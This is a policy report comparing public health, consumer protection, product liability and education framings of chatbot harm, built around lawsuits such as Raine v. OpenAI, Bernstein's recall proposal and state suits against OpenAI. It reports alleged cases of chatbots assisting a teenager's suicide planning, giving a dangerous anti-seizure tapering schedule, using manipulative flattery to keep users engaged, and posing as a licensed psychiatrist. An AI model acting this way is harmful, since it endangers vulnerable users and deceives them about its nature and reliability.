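# Public health, consumer protection, product liability and education framings of AI harm, and what policy follows from each

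## What does it mean to frame an AI harm, and which framings compete?

AI harm is injury or loss that people suffer through the use of an AI system. Most of the disputes so far concern chatbots, and most of the lawsuits are American. Lawyers, regulators, doctors and teachers tend to describe the same injury differently, as a threat to public health, unfair business conduct, the result of a defective product, or a failure to teach people about a new technology. Each description suggests that a different institution should respond, and the institutions differ in what they must prove and what they can order.

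Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, started using OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, for help with schoolwork in September 2024. According to the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, filed by his family's lawyers, it became his closest confidant within months. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal plans and helped him with them, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from Tech Justice Law Project, a legal group behind the suit.

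Four kinds of institution could take up this case. A civil court already has it, because Adam's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. A consumer protection authority could ask whether OpenAI misled families about the safety of its product. Nine US states have since sued the company on roughly that ground, eight of them on a single day in October 2026, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. A health regulator could ask why a product that teenagers turn to in distress reached them without independent testing. Adam first used the product for homework, so an education department could ask what anyone had taught him or his parents about it.

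### Frames and venues

The usual account of framing comes from communication research. In *Framing*, Robert Entman (1993) drew together scattered uses of the word and defined framing as selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more prominent, so that an audience takes a particular view of the matter. A frame may define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgement on whoever caused it, and suggest a remedy. Entman's example was American news coverage of foreign civil wars during the cold war, in which reporters treated the wars as problems, identified communist rebels as the cause, judged the rebels to be atheistic aggressors and commended US support for the other side. A frame need not contain all four elements, and a single sentence can contain several.

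A frame selects some aspects of an issue and leaves out others, which can change how people respond. Entman's best-known example is an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the question counted lives saved, 72% chose the programme that would save 200 for certain. When it counted deaths, only 22% chose the identical programme, under which 400 would die. Entman also cites a survey on AIDS, which is closer to the subject of this report. A majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Both results concern how people answer questions, and whether framing affects legislation in a similar way is a separate and harder question.

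For policy purposes, a framing is a description of a problem that also implies its cause, who is responsible and what should be done. *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), an article from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, contains all of these parts. It identifies the problem as damage to children's physical, mental and developmental health, caused by missing guardrails, addictive design and the displacement of real relationships. It faults the American habit of letting information technology reach the public with little scrutiny while testing drugs for years, and it proposes barring minors from AI companions and removing the addictive features. The argument is coherent, but it leaves out whatever doesn't fit the comparison with medicine, such as adults who have been harmed, whom a ban on minors would not protect, and teenagers who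 say the chatbots help.

A venue is a body with authority to decide a question, such as a court, an agency, a legislature or a school board. Advocates often look for the venue most likely to favour them, which political scientists call venue shopping, and the right framing helps them get a hearing there. A venue's powers can also shape the framing. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI that "the recent deaths are unacceptable". OpenAI needed their approval for a corporate restructuring at the time, and the San Mateo Daily Journal quotes them describing safe deployment as a duty under OpenAI's charitable mission. Charity law is an unusual framing for a chatbot death, but it matched the power the two officials had.

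The same court can hear more than one framing of an AI harm. In their suit against OpenAI, the Raines' lawyers made product liability claims of defective design, missing warnings and negligence, and a consumer protection claim of deceptive business practices under California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*.

### The four framings compared

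| Framing | Cause assumed | Body that acts | Proof needed | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | A hazard to which many people are exposed | Health agencies and legislatures | Higher rates of harm among the exposed | Testing before sale, limits on access |
| Consumer protection | Misleading or unfair business conduct | FTC and state attorneys general | A practice that misleads or injures consumers | Orders to stop, penalties, refunds |
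| Product liability | A flawed design or a missing warning | Civil courts, when a victim sues | A defect that injured this person | Compensation |
| Education | Users who lack knowledge or skill | Education departments and schools | A gap that teaching can close | Lessons, guidance, school rules |

As the column on proof shows, much of the practical difference between the framings is in what has to be proved. A health agency can act on a rate of harm without knowing which individuals were hurt, while a court that awards compensation has to connect a particular product to a particular person's injury. A consumer authority can sometimes win a case based on an advertisement, before anyone can show an injury. The education framing doesn't require anyone to prove fault, so it is the easiest of the four to adopt, but it also requires the least of the company.

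Legislators can combine these framings. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), Virginia's legislative Joint Commission on Technology and Science proposed requiring operators to report dangerous incidents to state health departments, having the attorney general impose civil penalties, and banning companies from passing off a chatbot as a licensed professional. The framings therefore compete for attention and over which policy response comes first more than they exclude one another.

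There are other framings besides these four. Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, over a bot called "Emilie" that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". The suit frames the harm as a professional licensing violation, so it needs no theory of addiction or defective design. Montana's suit against OpenAI includes privacy claims about the company's collection of data from minors.

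### The institutions

Five kinds of institution recur in American disputes, and each has a rough counterpart in Europe.

- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that polices "unfair or deceptive" practices, the legal category for harmful or misleading business conduct. Its UK counterpart is the Competition and Markets Authority, which since April 2025 has been able to rule on breaches itself and impose fines without going to court, as its chief executive, Sarah Cardell (2025), explained in *Our new consumer enforcement regime*. In the EU, national consumer authorities do this work and the European Commission coordinates them.
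- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs and higher-risk medical devices may go on sale in the United States. The UK has the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The EU splits the work on devices between certification bodies and national authorities.
- A state attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer, who can sue companies on the state's behalf. The nearest UK equivalent is the Trading Standards service of a local council, and in the EU it is again a national consumer authority.
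- Civil courts hear claims for compensation from injured people or their families. British and EU national courts do the same, though usually without a jury.
- The US Department of Education funds and advises, while states and local school districts decide most of what schools teach. England has the Department for Education, and EU countries have their own ministries.

An institution's name can suggest more reach than its legal powers give it. The FTC acted early on companion chatbots, ordering OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and others in September 2025 to explain how they test their chatbots' safety and limit the effects on children. It used section 6(b) of its founding statute, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FDA has taken a narrower approach. At a meeting of its digital health advisers two months later, the chair, Ami Bhatt, said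 the committee would focus only on devices meant to diagnose, treat or prevent mental illness, not on widely available generative AI tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on regulating generative AI in medical devices.

The European rules also depend on a product's intended purpose. MHRA's *Digital mental health technology qualification and classification* tells developers to consider what the manufacturer intends a mental health app for and how the app works. The manufacturer's claims in its instructions, labels and advertising largely determine the intended purpose, as the law firm Bristows explains in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes*. An app sold as a friend, with no medical claims, will therefore usually fall outside medical device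 law on both sides of the Atlantic, however many of its users are ill. Calling companion apps a public health problem would not change that unless the law, or the regulator's reading of it, also changed.

### The harms in dispute

People often confuse a harm with its framing. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) sort AI harms into six categories: misinformation, biased automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm. They argue that policy works better the more precisely lawmakers identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it, but warn that one practice can fall into several categories. The disputes over chatbots mostly concern psychological harm, along with some physical injuries and some damage to learning.

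The lawsuits mainly concern suicide and self-harm. Garcia v. Character Technologies, which a mother brought over the death of her 14-year-old son, preceded the Raine case. The plaintiffs no longer come only from the United States. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes a family in Rabieh, Lebanon, that is suing OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib.

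Delusions are a second recurring complaint. Users come to believe a chatbot's false claims and lose touch with people who might correct them. JCOTS cites a New York Times count of more than 50 cases of psychological crisis associated with chatbot use. Emotional dependence is usually less dramatic. Some users become obsessively attached to a chatbot, withdraw from other people, and grieve when a software update changes its personality.

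Bad medical advice can injure people who are neither lonely nor deluded. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports an allegation by the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Lost learning is the vaguest of the five harms. The worry is that students hand over the thinking that schoolwork is supposed to train, and the state attorneys general include damage to critical thinking among their complaints against OpenAI. Lost learning is hard to build a lawsuit on because the injury doesn't happen on a particular day.

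Many of these cases involve a companion chatbot, which here means an AI system that simulates an ongoing personal relationship, whether on its own app or inside a general assistant. In a 2025 British survey of users aged 13 to 17 that JCOTS cites, 79% had used an AI companion, and 78% named ChatGPT as their favourite. American figures vary widely depending on whether a survey asks about specialist products or AI companions in general. Pew found that 9% of teenagers had used Character.AI, the one specialist companion product in its results, while Common Sense Media found that 72% had used AI companions in general. A law that covers only products sold as companions would miss most of the behaviour that worries its sponsors.

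### An invented companion app

An invented example makes the framings easier to compare. A companion app has 1,000,000 weekly users, of whom 100,000 are under 18. Each week, 0.15% of users (1,500 people) show signs of suicidal planning in their chats. A safer design would cost the company $2 million a year, or $2 per weekly user.

The 1,500 are people in trouble, but some would be in the same state without the app, so they cannot all be counted as harmed by it. People who are already lonely or depressed may be more likely to download a companion. Multiplying by 52 would not give a yearly total, because one person may show the signs for many weeks. The figures also do not show how many of the 1,500 are minors. There would be 150 if the rate were the same at every age, but that is an assumption.

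A health official would start from the 1,500 and ask how many fewer there would be under the safer design. The FTC would read the advertisements and sign-up screens and ask what the company had led the parents of 100,000 minors to believe. A plaintiff's lawyer needs one identifiable user who was injured, along with a chat log, and would tell the jury that preventing the injury would have cost $2 million. An education department could offer lessons to all 100,000 minors but would have no say over whether the company spent the $2 million.

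## What would treating AI harm as a public health problem change?

Public health officials try to prevent disease and injury across a whole population. They look first at rates of harm, and they generally prefer changing the source of a harm to treating its victims one by one. For chatbots, that would mean using the tools regulators apply to drugs and cars, such as testing before sale and recalls.

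### How the method works

Public health officials begin by agreeing on what qualifies as a case. They then collect reports and divide the total by the number of people exposed. Road safety officials count deaths per mile driven so that they don't mistake heavier traffic for more dangerous cars.

Investigators then look for causes by comparing people who were exposed with similar people who were not. They consider the person, the product and the surroundings together. In a fatal crash the driver may have been drunk, the steering column may have crushed the driver's chest, and the road may have lacked a barrier.

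Officials next choose where to intervene, starting as close to the source of the harm as they can. Primary prevention means removing that source before it hurts anyone. A steering column that collapses on impact protects careless drivers as well as careful ones, while a safety campaign mainly helps people who were already inclined to listen. Screening people for early signs of harm and treating the injured are still necessary, but they come later and usually reach fewer people. Finally, officials check whether the rate fell, preferably by comparing with a group that did not get the new measure.

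Outsiders struggle to count harms from chatbots because the companies hold the conversation logs. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein had urged the US Senate to invest in independent research that follows AI users over time. A senator who was drafting a bill to open AI companies to outside researchers then asked him about a similar bill for social media platforms. Prinstein (2025) replied in *Questions for the Record for Mitch Prinstein* that such legislation was essential.

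Public health researchers also study the commercial determinants of health, meaning the ways companies' products, prices, marketing and lobbying affect a population's health. Most of the early examples came from tobacco, alcohol and processed food. This approach counts companies' choices as causes alongside individuals' choices. When a teenager stays up until 3 a.m. with a companion chatbot, for example, investigators also ask who designed the message that appeared when the teenager tried to log off.

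### Who describes AI this way

In January 2026 the Delft Digital Ethics Centre, a Dutch university group, held an online workshop for more than 30 specialists in AI, mental health, ethics and public policy, with support from the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) gives their three recommendations. First, governments, health systems and industry should recognise generative AI use as a public mental health concern, and their response should cover all generative AI, including products not designed for mental health. Second, assessments of AI systems should track mental health, including long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence. Third, developers of mental health tools should design them with clinicians and people who have experienced mental illness, including young people.

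The first recommendation goes well beyond current medical regulation because it covers the general assistants that many people use for emotional support. However, it does not bind any government. The participants were advising WHO, which reported their conclusions as a departmental update. Mondai, an AI centre on the Delft campus, describes the workshop's aim as developing initial guidelines and research directions.

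Psychologists and campaigners have organised separately in the United States. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, announced in February that it was joining the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, which Zak Stein had founded with support from Prinstein, the University of North Carolina and the Center for Humane Technology. The group later dropped "Harms" from its name. It held its first conference in Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October, according to the AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026). As SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports, participants agreed on seven areas in urgent need of research:

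- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- learning and other cognitive functions
- attachment and relationships
- emotion regulation and identity
- overreliance and dependency
- how people come by their information
- the development of children and adolescents

They also planned shared research infrastructure and a continually updated literature review. Policy and public health groups promised to work with psychologists on safety testing.

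Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, a partner in the event, declared a public health emergency there. In American law the health secretary declares such emergencies, which can release money and relax some rules, so Hashad was making a point about urgency. The coalition's own literature review describes its purpose as bridging research and advocacy, which is relevant when weighing its conclusions. Fairplay's announcement invites people aged 18 or over who have noticed changes in behaviour, mood or relationships after long use of an AI system to submit their stories anonymously. These stories may help researchers decide what to look for, but they cannot show how common such changes are, because nobody knows how many users had no such experience. They also come only from adults, although children are one of the coalition's main concerns.

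Most of these groups are still asking for the evidence that the first two steps of the method require. SmarterArticles describes a position paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, led by Jake Linardon of Deakin University, that calls for comparative trials and standard safety tests for AI in mental health care. PATH's Consumer AI and Mental Wellbeing Commission, a new global body, similarly aims to find out what these tools do, for whom and at what risk.

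Critics can object that describing AI use itself as a mental health concern treats ordinary behaviour as illness. A widower who chats with an AI companion every evening has a habit, and calling it a symptom could shame him and inflate the count of people who are ill. The coalition refers only to "addictive-like" use, which stops short of a diagnosis. Defenders of the public health approach can answer that regulating a hazard requires no judgement about the people exposed to it, just as a seat belt rule does not imply that drivers are ill. That answer is good for rules about the product but weaker when the company or a school starts screening users, because somebody then has to decide which conversations count as signs of disease.

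### Bernstein's proposal

Law professor Gaia Bernstein gives the most detailed legal version of the public health framing in *From Bans to Recalls* (Brookings, 2026). Bernstein divides the harm from companion chatbots into three layers and argues that most legislation reaches only the first.

| Layer of harm | How it arises | Typical laws and bills | What a recall could require |
|---|---|---|---|
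| Missing guardrails | Bots encourage self-harm, sexually exploit minors or feed delusions | Duties to detect such chats, offer help or alert a parent | Working safeguards |
| Engagement design | Human-like personas and flattery build attachment | Reminders that the bot is not human, breaks, duties of loyalty to users | Removal of those features |
| Lost social skills | Time with bots replaces dealings with other people | Bars on companion bots for minors | Evidence that the product does not disrupt social development |

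Companies increasingly depend on advertising, so they design chatbots to keep people using them, an example of what public health calls a commercial determinant of health. One bot told a departing user, "Please don't leave, I need you!" Bernstein thinks adolescents are especially vulnerable because the parts of the brain that respond to social reward develop before those that control impulses. A company that made its bot less absorbing would lose users to competitors, so Bernstein expects no improvement without a rule that binds every company.

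Support for the third layer is thinner. Bernstein argues that bots spare young people the embarrassment and disagreement through which they learn to get along with others, and that the resulting loneliness damages physical health. The brief cites the US Surgeon General's findings that a lack of social connection raises the risk of premature death by 26% and of stroke by 32%. It also cites a fall in the time Americans aged 15 to 24 spend with friends, from about 150 minutes a day in 2003 to 35 in 2024. But the Surgeon General's report put the figure at about 40 minutes in 2020, before companion chatbots were in wide use. The pandemic affected that year, but the long decline plainly had causes other than chatbots. Some early studies of heavy users suggest that companions may make loneliness worse, but this trend is not evidence that they do.

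**From intent to impact.** Bernstein would have regulators look at a product's actual effects on people's health instead of its intended purpose. The brief cites regulators' 2013 decision to cover standalone software as a precedent. Previously, they had supervised only software built into equipment such as X-ray machines. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the international definition adopted that year widened the range of things that could be devices but still required an intended medical purpose.

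Premarket approval requires a maker to show a regulator that a product is safe before selling it. The maker of an AI companion would have to show that the bot stays within guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. Testing the guardrails could take days, but testing whether the bot displaces human relationships could take years, since a child's social skills develop slowly. Critics already complain that premarket approval is slow for drugs.

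Bernstein replies that a refusal is rarely final. More than a third of drug applications receive a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually succeed. This answers the objection that requiring approval amounts to a permanent ban, but approval can still be slow. Of the 21 new drugs the FDA turned down in 2023, it had approved 11 by the end of 2024, leaving 10 unapproved at least a year after refusal. The brief sets aside the wider debate about whether FDA review works well.

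Bernstein's three conditions cover only harms, and omitting benefits seems to me more serious than the delay. The FDA approves drugs with dangerous side effects if the benefits justify them. Under Bernstein's conditions, a companion that relieved depression in adults who had no other treatment could fail if some of them used it for hours a day.

### Recalls and bans

Approval before release comes too late for companions already in use, and a chatbot can change within weeks of passing a test. Bernstein therefore wants monitoring for as long as a product stays in use. Bernstein's brief cites OpenAI's change to how ChatGPT responds to suicidal thoughts, which it attributes to competition for users. Device law offers a partial answer to constant updates, because since 2022 makers have been able to get a plan of future changes approved in advance, without a new review for each one. Such a plan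 works for changes that engineers can specify beforehand, which is difficult with a new model whose personality emerges in training.

To support monitoring, Bernstein would compel companies to report adverse effects and changes in use, such as hours spent with a bot. Schools that deploy AI tutors might have to report too, because they see effects that the developer does not. Bernstein responds to the complaint that this would burden companies by arguing that they already collect such data for advertising and training.

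A recall corrects a product or removes it from the market until it meets a safety standard. Manufacturers of cars and medical devices start most recalls themselves, knowing that a regulator could otherwise order one. A companion app would be easier to recall than a car with a faulty airbag because the company could disable a harmful feature for every user through a software update. Car makers already fix some defects remotely, and the road safety regulator still supervises those repairs.

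Bernstein argues that proposed bans on companion bots for minors amount to product recalls. The main example is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would require companies to verify users' ages and bar minors from bots that simulate friendship or other emotional relationships. Customer service bots and travel planners could stay available to everyone. Bernstein sees the bill as withdrawing an unsafe product from one group until the maker redesigns it. Bills that let parents consent to their children's use do not count as recalls, because some children would keep access to the unsafe version.

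The comparison fits some bills better than others. A New York bill lists particular unsafe features, such as emotional appeals and remembering personal details, and a company could remove those features and return to the market. The GUARD Act defines the forbidden product by its purpose of simulating companionship. For minors, it works much more like a ban, because a companion bot could not return to the market by passing safety tests, and a bot that no longer simulated companionship would be a different product.

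Bernstein prefers to call the measure a recall because bans provoke complaints of paternalism. Calling it a recall moves attention from what children may do to what companies must prove. Parents who think their 16-year-old should be able to use an AI companion will still object, since the state overrules them under either name. For adults, Bernstein proposes withdrawing only bots that lack guardrails, encourage suicide or induce psychosis.

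Other critics doubt that the rules would work, because children will lie about their age and companies can move abroad. Bernstein answers that a rule can change the default without stopping every evasion, and that Apple and Google could remove offending apps from their American stores wherever the developer is based. Bernstein also expects the proposal to survive free-speech objections because it targets design features.

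The hardest objection is that companions help some people. Some users cannot afford therapy, live far from a clinic or are ashamed to ask for help, and some teenagers have no safe adult to talk to. Bernstein cites, in a footnote, a study in which 3% of participants said the companion app Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. The brief's reply is that companions may relieve loneliness at first but deepen it with heavy use, and that young people with weak social skills are the most likely to retreat into them. The brief does not cover chatbots used for therapy or the care of older people, so it offers no answer for patients who go untreated.

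### What health authorities can do now

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The intent requirement exists partly because almost anything can affect health, and without it the FDA could claim authority over ordinary products such as armchairs and televisions.

The FDA can infer what a company intends from other evidence, despite the company's disclaimer. In 1996 the agency claimed authority over cigarettes, arguing that manufacturers knew about and exploited the effects of nicotine. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000, holding that Congress had not given the agency power over tobacco, and did not decide whether the evidence of intent was sufficient. Evidence that a company deliberately built emotional dependence into an AI companion might support a similar argument,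 though Congress made that harder in 2016 when it excluded from the definition of a medical device software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating disease.

Bernstein says that the proposal requires only a broader view of which software has health implications, not an expansion of FDA authority. That is hard to reconcile with a statute under which the FDA's authority depends on intent. The brief also concedes that no agency can now order a recall of companion bots, and that the whole framework requires first giving that power to the FDA, the FTC or a new body.

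In November 2025 the FDA's digital health advisers considered only products intended for medical use, as their chair had said they would. The agency asked them about a hypothetical prescription chatbot that would give therapy to adults with major depression, and about variations including a non-prescription version and one for children. Members thought such chatbots could widen access to care, but worried that they would miss signs of suicidal intent or give false information. The FDA had not then authorised any generative AI device for mental health. Its August 2026 request for comments also concerned medical devices, and it imposed no duties on anyone.

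Health ministries have wide reach but little power over software companies. They can fund treatment and research, add questions about chatbots to national surveys, and advise doctors to ask patients about them. The Surgeon General's warnings about loneliness and social media did not require any company to change its product. Mandatory incident reporting, which Virginia's technology commission has proposed, would at least let health departments count incidents.

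Licensing law is stronger but covers less. States decide who may practise medicine or psychotherapy, and they can take anyone who does so without a licence to court. Pennsylvania's suit over the Character.AI bot that posed as a psychiatrist relies on this power. Illinois went further in 2025 and banned the use of AI to provide therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Neither approach does much about a bot presented only as a friend.

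The epilepsy case against OpenAI shows a gap in these powers. If a company sold software that helped patients plan cuts to their anti-seizure medicine, the FDA could treat it as a device and demand evidence of safety. ChatGPT allegedly produced such a schedule, but OpenAI offers it as a general assistant, so its safety is now being questioned in a lawsuit filed after a death. A public health agency with the powers that Bernstein describes could investigate earlier how often ChatGPT gives dosing advice and how often that advice is dangerous.

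### Applying the method to the companion app

Counting cases is hard because detectors make mistakes. Suppose a detector in the invented app catches 90% of the 1,500 users who show signs of suicidal planning each week, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake, so about 12% of the flagged users are real cases. Clinicians would need to read a random sample of flagged and unflagged chats to correct the count. The errors also affect what the company should do with a flag. Showing a crisis line number to everyone flagged does little harm, but calling the police or parents about nearly 10,000 wrongly flagged people every week would do a lot of harm.

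The regulator could then test whether the app's design contributes to the problem by having the company give the safer version to a random half of its users. If the new design cuts the rate by a fifth, about 600 people in that half will show the signs in a given week, compared with 750 in the other. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 37, so the effect should be visible quickly. It would be harder to detect among minors. If their rate is the same as everyone else's, about 60 would show the signs in one half and 75 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. The regulator would need several weeks of data, and the extra weeks would add less information than new users would, because many of the same teenagers would reappear each week.

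If the trial succeeded, the regulator could order the safer design for everyone through a software update. In an average week, 300 fewer people would show the signs. At $2 million a year, this would cost about $38,500 a week, or roughly $128 for each of those people. Few health programmes would reject that price, but the company has no reason to pay it if the safer app is also less absorbing and its rivals do nothing.

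If the version offered to minors still failed the safety standard, the regulator could withdraw it from all 100,000 of them until the company showed that a redesigned version met the standard. Assuming equal rates at every age, this would affect only 150 of the original 1,500 weekly cases, since the other 1,350 would be among adults. The withdrawal could itself cause distress, as an update that altered a companion's personality did among adult users, so the company would need to warn users in advance and direct them to other help. The app would record no cases among minors after the withdrawal, even if all of them had moved to a general chatbot, so officials would need school surveys and hospital records to find out whether any of them were better off.

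## What can consumer protection law do about AI harm?

Unlike the FDA, consumer protection authorities can act against a companion app whatever its maker intends it for. They must show that the company misled its customers or treated them unfairly, and US law has a separate test for each.

### Deception and unfairness

Under the test the FTC set out in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. Material means likely to affect people's choices, such as a parent's decision to let a child sign up. Many state courts use a similar test.

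The FTC decides whether an advertisement is deceptive by asking what it conveys to its audience, whether that is true and whether it would matter to a customer. It does not have to show that anyone believed the claim or was harmed by it. Companies must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it, so an untested claim can be deceptive even without proof that it is false. In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay, which sold a chatbot as a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. The FTC did not have to find a customer who had lost a case, and DoNotPay settled for $193,000.

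A state can prove that a company misled parents about a chatbot's safety without proving that the chatbot made any child ill. Evidence of injuries still helps because it can show that the claim was false and persuade a judge to impose a larger penalty.

A company can be completely honest about its product and still engage in an unfair practice. Under a test that Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

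Unfairness is usually harder to prove, because the agency has to connect the practice to an injury. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC accepted financial losses and risks to health and safety as injuries, but said that emotional harm alone would not ordinarily be enough. A raised risk of suicide easily counts as a health risk, but loneliness or grief over a changed chatbot is hard to fit under this standard.

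States can use broader tests. Florida's courts have called a practice unfair if it violates settled public policy and is unethical, oppressive or seriously harmful to consumers. In its suit against OpenAI, Florida relies on this older test and the three-part test. Under the older test, a judge could rule against a practice as unethical without fully weighing what users gain from it.

### What the FTC can order, and what it has done

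In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companion chatbot companies to provide information on how they test for safety, make money from engagement, approve characters and tell parents about risks. It has not yet published a report from the inquiry. An earlier FTC study of social media and video streaming took almost four years, from orders in December 2020 to a report in September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot report would describe products that the companies had since replaced several times.

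An enforcement investigation can lead to a case against a particular company. The FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). The news broke a day after technology executives signed an accord on self-regulation at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). Curi reported that by mid-October the agency had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents (*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

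Most FTC cases end in a consent order, in which a company accepts obligations, often for 20 years, without admitting that it broke the law. The FTC can also ask a court for an injunction ordering a company to stop or change a practice. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive advertisement, but a company that later breaches its order faces penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the method the agency had used to win most of its refunds, and the remaining methods are slower.

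New leadership at the FTC can also undo the agency's orders. In 2024 the FTC barred the company Rytr from selling an AI tool that wrote customer reviews. New commissioners set the order aside in December 2025, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. State attorneys general can seek penalties for a first violation, and they have brought the largest government cases about chatbots.

### Florida's ten counts

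Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, four of them under the state's consumer protection statute.

| Count | Claim | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unfair practices | Poor safety testing, weak age checks and features that encourage compulsive use |
| 2 | Unconscionable practices | Take-it-or-leave-it terms that children cannot bargain over |
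| 3 | Deceptive practices | False assurances about safety, reliability and testing |
| 4 | Unfair collection of children's data | Data taken from under-13s without verified parental consent |
| 5 | Negligence | Careless design, testing and warnings |
| 6 | Gross negligence | Conscious disregard of danger, as in the rushed release of GPT-4o |
| 7 | Defective design | A product less safe than ordinary users expect, despite feasible alternatives |
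| 8 | Failure to warn | No warning about self-harm suggestions, addiction or cognitive decline |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation | The claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" |
| 10 | Public nuisance | Harm to the health, safety and peace of Florida's communities |

Counts 5 to 8 mostly fall under negligence and product liability law. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety, and Florida wants money and court orders to reduce the harm. Altman is a defendant on every count except fraudulent misrepresentation.

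The deception count probably needs the least proof. Florida contrasts OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT for health, farming and family life with the chatbot's record of errors, and alleges that the advertisements didn't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. OpenAI can argue that some of these statements are too vague to mislead anyone. Courts usually tolerate general boasts, and the claim that safety is "core to our mission" may be one. The promise that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" is more specific, and a court could compare it with what happens when a teenager opens a new account.

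Florida also claims that ChatGPT's use of first-person pronouns and emotional language is deceptive because it suggests human characteristics. This theory is more ambitious, since most adults know they are using software and deception is judged by how a reasonable consumer would understand the message. Florida could have a stronger argument about children, because the FTC judges a message aimed at a particular group from that group's point of view.

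In the children's data count, Florida argues that breaking the rules under the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act is itself an unfair practice under state law. Florida expressly disclaims any federal claim, and that choice affected which court would hear the case. In July the suit was before a federal judge, Aileen Cannon, and Florida was asking for its return to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). A federal judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

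On 28 September, Uthmeier then asked for a temporary injunction that would block ChatGPT's development and restrict OpenAI (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). That is a lot to ask for before trial. As far as news reports show, the court has not yet ruled.

### The eight suits of October 2026

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts on 14 October. The states share outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting harmful products as safe, particularly to parents. They argue that several of the company's choices contributed to a false appearance of safety, including its largely abandoned non-profit status, an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research, and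 the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app.

The states also argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be flattering and humanlike to keep users engaged and build dependence. They made a similar case against Meta over social media. Data collection from minors is another recurring complaint. Iowa adds a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

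State consumer protection laws differ. Nebraska's suit against OpenAI relies on two general statutes against unfair and deceptive trade and on the state's newer Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). The design code sets duties for online services used by children, so the state doesn't have to rely only on what OpenAI told parents.

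The states suing OpenAI want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want to restrict self-improving AI models unless the developer can show that the models are aligned with human values. Nonprofits went further in November, suing under California's unfair competition law to halt frontier AI development. An order about self-improving models would be much harder to justify as a remedy for misleading parents than an order about a chatbot's safety claims.

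OpenAI has pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and age-specific protections, and wants states to make policy for the whole industry and "not just one company". In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter safeguards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI has a fair point, since an order against it would not bind other chatbot makers. But new controls cannot show that its earlier safety claims were true.

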